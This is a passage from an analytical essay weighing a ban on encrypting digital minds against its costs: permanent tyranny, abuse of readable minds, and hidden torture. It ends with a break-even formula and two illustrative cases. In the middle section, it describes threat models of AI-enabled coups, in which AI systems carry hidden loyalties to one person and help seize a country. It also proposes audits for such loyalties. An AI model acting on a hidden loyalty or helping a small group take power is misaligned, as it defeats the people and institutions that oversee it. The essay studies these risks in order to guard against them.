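Premise 5 of the argument for a ban is that the ban would prevent more harm than it would cause. The worst harm it could cause is a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, because a system able to stop every secret weapons designer could also stop every secret opponent of the government. A ban would also expose digital minds to anyone who gained access to them, and someone with full access could do much more than read them.

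### How tyrannies have ended

Totalitarian governments demand complete obedience from everyone they rule and enforce it with surveillance, mass violence and an official ideology. In the twentieth century they killed tens of millions of people, but most lasted only a few decades. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, attributes their decline to three causes. Foreign armies defeated some, such as Nazi Germany and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge. Rival groups or popular movements undermined others from within. Some softened or collapsed after a harsh ruler died or stepped down.

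In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that a ruler's death made a great difference in both of the largest communist states. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or the world has been lucky. If it is their nature, he thinks they probably do not count as a global catastrophic risk.

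A worldwide system for reading minds could weaken each of these forces. It would have to cover every country, since a single refuge could defeat its purpose, so a tyrant who took it over would face no foreign rivals. People who wanted to resist could not plan in secret, because the freedom tags in Bostrom's Panopticon would pick up their first conversation. An overseer who could read digital minds might notice a mind's discontent before it told anyone. Even the dictator's death might not end the regime. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could order an AI system to go on pursuing the same goals afterward, with many copies and error-correcting software to keep those goals from changing. Bostrom and Shulman note that exact copies of digital minds could enforce a constitution almost indefinitely, whether it protected minorities or a tyrant.

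Surveillance has failed to save governments before. East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 employees in 1989, for a population of about 16 million, but the government fell within months once large crowds took to the streets. But that system depended on officers to read the informers' reports and on soldiers who were willing to fire on the crowds. Software could do the reading, and autonomous weapons might not refuse an order.

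Surveillance may also do harm without producing a permanent tyranny. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how AI surveillance gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. They treat such shifts as existential risk factors, which are conditions that make a catastrophe more likely or leave people less able to respond to one. They estimate no probabilities and deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so their paper can't show how this danger compares with that of a black ball.

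### Estimates of the risk

In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan repeats his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.5 percent per century. 80,000 Hours arrives at 0.3 percent over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule feasible, a 25 percent chance that somebody then attempts it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds.

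The two estimates are close, but that does little to confirm either one. No such regime has ever existed, so both rest on judgment. They also describe different events. Caplan means a world government, while 80,000 Hours also includes a dictator who entrenches control over one large country.

Caplan's conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes, are more relevant to a ban that one authority would have to enforce everywhere. He lowers his figure to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country is left. This 250-fold difference probably overstates the danger of countries uniting peacefully, because some of it must come from tyrants who create a single country by conquering the world. With cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality traits, his figure is 3 percent if people keep their reproductive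 freedom and 10 percent if governments regulate the technology extensively. Only the government's control over the screening differs between these two cases. If mind reading is similar, much of the danger comes from giving a government the right to use it on everyone.

Caplan fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government that then turns totalitarian. But he says on Econlib that he has never lost a night's sleep over this, and that readers who come to fear for their own future are taking him too seriously.

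### Who would control the readers

More recently, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined how small groups might use AI to take power. Its paper *AI-enabled coups* argues that once AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires.

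80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains how an AI system secretly loyal to one person could pass on that loyalty as AI systems take over the work of building their successors. Eventually, a descendant could control part of an army. Even a small part might be enough to seize a country, because a few battalions have sometimes done so after persuading other forces not to intervene.

If such a group controlled an authority that reads minds, it could find out which digital officials and soldiers would resist a coup before attempting one. But readability also protects against coups. Auditors can search the AI systems in an army or a ministry for hidden loyalties only if those systems run unencrypted, and 80,000 Hours considers such audits one of the more workable safeguards. The fear of tyranny is therefore a good reason to require that minds in positions of public power be readable,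 but it is also a reason to leave private minds alone.

### Bostrom's replies

As one safeguard against tyranny, Bostrom suggests dividing control of the system among several independent parties. Suppose that five parties hold keys, and each has a 10 percent chance per century of falling under a would-be tyrant's control. If the system requires all five keys, the tyrant has only one chance in 100,000 of getting them, but a 41 percent chance of controlling at least one party and being able to use its veto to shut the monitoring down. If any three keys are enough, the tyrant has about a 0.9 percent chance of being able to misuse the system, and the same chance of being able to block it.

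These figures assume that the parties are compromised independently. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI holds only three of the nine seats on a national AI council but also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Apex doesn't need to seize control, because its systems determine what the other members see. Dividing the keys among several parties therefore achieves little if they all depend on the same supplier for information.

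Bostrom argues that a calm, early project could forestall a worse one. Building early is safer if the chance that the early system leads to tyranny is less than the chance that a crisis would otherwise cause a government to build a hurried system, multiplied by the chance that the hurried system would lead to tyranny. If the early system carries a 2 percent risk of tyranny and the hurried one 10 percent, the chance of a crisis that leads a government to build the hurried system has to be more than 20 percent.

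The comparison also assumes that a panicked government would not make the early system harsher. Bostrom himself quotes a warning about this from Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and someone might eventually misuse them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence.

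Critics complain that Bostrom's paper covers too little of how governments have used surveillance, given that it appeared in a policy journal and opens with a list of policy implications. Bostrom admits that he says "almost nothing" about the potential downsides. That is a fair way to limit a paper, but history bears directly on his claim that calm preparation is safer. Dutch officials created unusually thorough population registers in peacetime for ordinary administration, and these recorded people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and they and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population. One case cannot refute a claim about probabilities, but it shows that the good intentions of a system's builders may matter little once someone else controls it.

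Lastly, Bostrom replies that protection against Type-1 vulnerabilities might be worth even a net increase in the risk of tyranny. That depends on the size of each risk, and the two risks may not be independent.

### Whether oppression creates more plotters

Ćirković fears that growing surveillance could start a vicious circle. It would lead to creeping totalitarianism, which would radicalize more people against humanity (he calls this the Ye Wenjie effect) and so make the world more vulnerable. Even so, he accepts that something like the Panopticon may be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

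Ćirković's evidence is thin. He relies mainly on the story of Ye Wenjie in *The Three-Body Problem*. He also cites scholars, including Hannah Arendt, who have described a morbid streak in totalitarian movements, and he mentions the Spanish Falangists' slogan "Long live death!" But a movement's fascination with death doesn't show how many people went on to seek the end of civilization. The novel is also mixed evidence, because Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire whose misanthropy comes from radical environmentalism. Ćirković presents no data and calls for further research.

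The best-known real cases do not fit the theory well. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, and RISE and Ted Kaczynski in the United States. These cases don't rule the effect out, since totalitarian states may have jailed or killed similar people before anyone heard of them. Oppression creates rebels, but most want their own people to outlive the tyrant, so they would have little use for a plague that kills everyone, though some might be willing to destroy a capital city. The effect is therefore more plausible in a world like "easy nukes" than in one like "moderately easy bio-doom".

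If monitoring creates new plotters, how much that matters depends on how well it stops attacks. If it stops a fraction f of attacks but multiplies the number of plotters by g, the remaining danger is g(1 − f) times the original. A system that stops half of all attacks is useless if it doubles the number of plotters. One that stops 99.9 percent would have to multiply them by more than a thousand to increase the danger. The most dangerous outcome would be a system that embittered many people and then broke down, because the plotters would remain after the protection was gone.

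### What access to a digital mind allows

A freedom tag films a person, and the film can't be made to suffer, but an overseer who reads the complete state of a digital mind holds a file from which a computer could run that mind again. Anyone who steals the file can copy the mind, rerun the same hour with different inputs, or edit the mind until it obeys.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine where such access could lead. Emma, whose developers usually monitor her without her knowledge, is an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds from thousands of brain scans. When the staff dislike one of her choices, they erase her memory and adjust her mind. They repeatedly pair unwanted thoughts with stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having them. Rather than let her sleep, they roll her back to an earlier, more productive state. For many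 office tasks, they start her up believing that she has just woken from a nap and is returning from a nice vacation. Some copies exist only long enough to solve one part of a problem. One stage of this treatment lasts about 10 million subjective years but just under two calendar years. OpenMind eventually prepares special editions of Emma for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including deception, brainwashing, destruction and the infliction of suffering. They present her case as an illustration, not a forecast. OpenMind also wants to make Emma safe and profitable, whereas an overseer looking for weapons needs only to read a mind's computation. A ban on encryption would not require anyone to deceive, brainwash, destroy or hurt a digital mind, but it would remove the technical barrier to doing so. Digital minds would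 have to rely on the law and on their overseers' restraint.

A government might offer to compensate the minds it monitored. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can benefit them later, once strict safety measures are no longer needed. Bradley and Saad doubt that benefits erase a wrong, since a past favor to a colleague does not excuse punching her in the nose. They add that a benefit in one life cannot compensate for a harm in another, so giving one copy of a digital mind a pleasant life does nothing for a copy that a company deleted.

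Copying also makes a single security failure much worse. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use them against every other copy. Conquest becomes more tempting because an invader who replaces a digital population keeps the hardware intact. As one safeguard, they propose letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. This could prevent unwanted alterations, but somebody would have to store the saved state, and a thief could steal it. An inspector that forgets what it reads would be safer, provided nobody could make it leave a copy behind.

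### Torture that nobody can see

Privacy can also protect an abuser. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could secretly create, imprison, torment or kill digital minds on a private computer. They conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run such minds, and that digital minds may need something like child protection services.

Christiano's secure home protects its occupant from whoever owns the hardware, but it would not stop the occupant from harming other minds. Someone could also encrypt a torture chamber with the victim inside, and an inspector looking at the ciphertext could not tell it from the home of a contented person.

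This argument assumes a more believable motive than premise 2 does, since cruelty is far more common than a wish to end civilization. But the argument supports milder monitoring. Monitoring that misses one hidden designer may fail completely, while monitoring that finds nine in ten torture chambers could prevent about nine-tenths of the suffering. Unlike the apocalyptic residual, many abusers would also fear punishment, so occasional random inspections might deter most of them.

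The security of the inspection system could matter as much as the number of abusers it catches. Suppose that a billion digital minds each live on a private computer, and that one owner in a million secretly torments a thousand additional minds. That makes a million victims, and inspectors who find 90 percent of them rescue 900,000. But suppose that making the computers readable to inspectors also creates one chance in a thousand each year that an attacker seizes all billion residents. The expected number of new victims is then a million a year, slightly more than the inspectors rescue. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected number is 10,000 a year, and inspection is clearly better.

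Examiners could avoid much of this conflict by checking a program before its owner encrypts it. They would confirm that it contains one willing mind, that the mind controls its own surroundings and can stop at any time, and that the program has too little spare computing power to run another mind at a useful speed. Large private computers that had not passed the check would remain open to inspection. This would protect most of the people Christiano designed his homes for, though it would deny them powerful private computers.

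### A break-even rule

To judge premise 5, one has to put these harms on a common scale. Let the value that devastation would destroy be one unit, and define five quantities:

- R is the yearly risk of devastation from hidden designers, which depends on how many there are and how likely each is to succeed.
- f is the fraction of that risk that monitoring averts, after allowing for missed plotters and hidden computers.
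- T is the yearly risk of permanent tyranny that monitoring adds.
- v is the value that such a tyranny would destroy, as a share of what devastation would destroy.
- h is the standing harm that monitoring does each year to those it watches, in the same units.

Monitoring is better than doing nothing if:

R × f > T × v + h

The figures in the following two cases are all illustrative. In both, devastation means the end of civilization, and a permanent tyranny is assumed to be equally bad, so v is 1. T is 0.03 percent, roughly the yearly difference between Caplan's estimates for a world with one country and a world that keeps all its countries. Monitoring is assumed to make each year of life 1 percent worse, and devastation to take the equivalent of a hundred years from everyone, so h is 1 percent of one year out of a hundred, or 0.01 percent of a unit.

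| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden designers, each with a one in 10 million chance per year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly risk of devastation (R) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fraction averted (f) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yearly benefit (R × f) | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| Yearly cost (T × v + h) | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Monitoring favored? | Yes | No |

The cases differ only in R, and the answer changes when R is about 0.044 percent a year, or 4 percent per century. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert expects a 15 percent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. That is roughly 0.2 percent a year, so hidden designers would have to account for about a fifth of that risk to justify monitoring, given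 the harms assumed here. They would also have to threaten civilization as a whole, which is a much higher standard than the survey's.

R is also the least certain input, because Sotos's and Cooper's assumptions about a single actor differ by a factor of a million or more. The fraction of attacks averted matters less, since even perfect monitoring could only double the benefit of a system that already stops half of them.

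The added risk of tyranny can also decide the result. In case A, monitoring stops being worthwhile if T rises above 0.08 percent. In case B, it becomes worthwhile if T falls slightly below zero, which might happen if Bostrom is right that an early system would prevent a worse one. The standing harm could also be much larger or smaller than the table assumes. If overseers treated the minds they read even a little like Emma, and made each year of life 10 percent worse, h would be 0.1 percent and monitoring would not be worthwhile in case A. If monitoring reduced ordinary crime enough to improve most lives, h would be negative.

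Whether monitoring is justified also depends on how severe the disaster would be. Bostrom's ordinary threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of humanity, from which the survivors might recover. If a permanent tyranny would destroy everything of value, it would be almost seven times as bad as that. Relative to this smaller disaster, v and h are both almost seven times as large, and the yearly loss from monitoring in case A rises to about 0.27 percent, three times the benefit. A probability of disaster that justifies monitoring to prevent extinction may therefore be too low to justify it to prevent devastation.

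The rule assumes that the danger lasts as long as the monitoring. If the danger in case A ended after ten years because somebody invented a defense, the total benefit of monitoring would be about 0.9 percent. If the government never dismantled the system, the accumulated harm would exceed that benefit after about 22 years.

Passing this test shows only that monitoring is better than doing nothing, and other measures might do better. Suppose that vetting, limits on computing power and the review of laboratory orders would together avert 80 percent of the risk, while causing harm equivalent to 0.005 percent a year. In case A, their net benefit would be 0.075 percent a year, compared with 0.05 percent for reading every mind.
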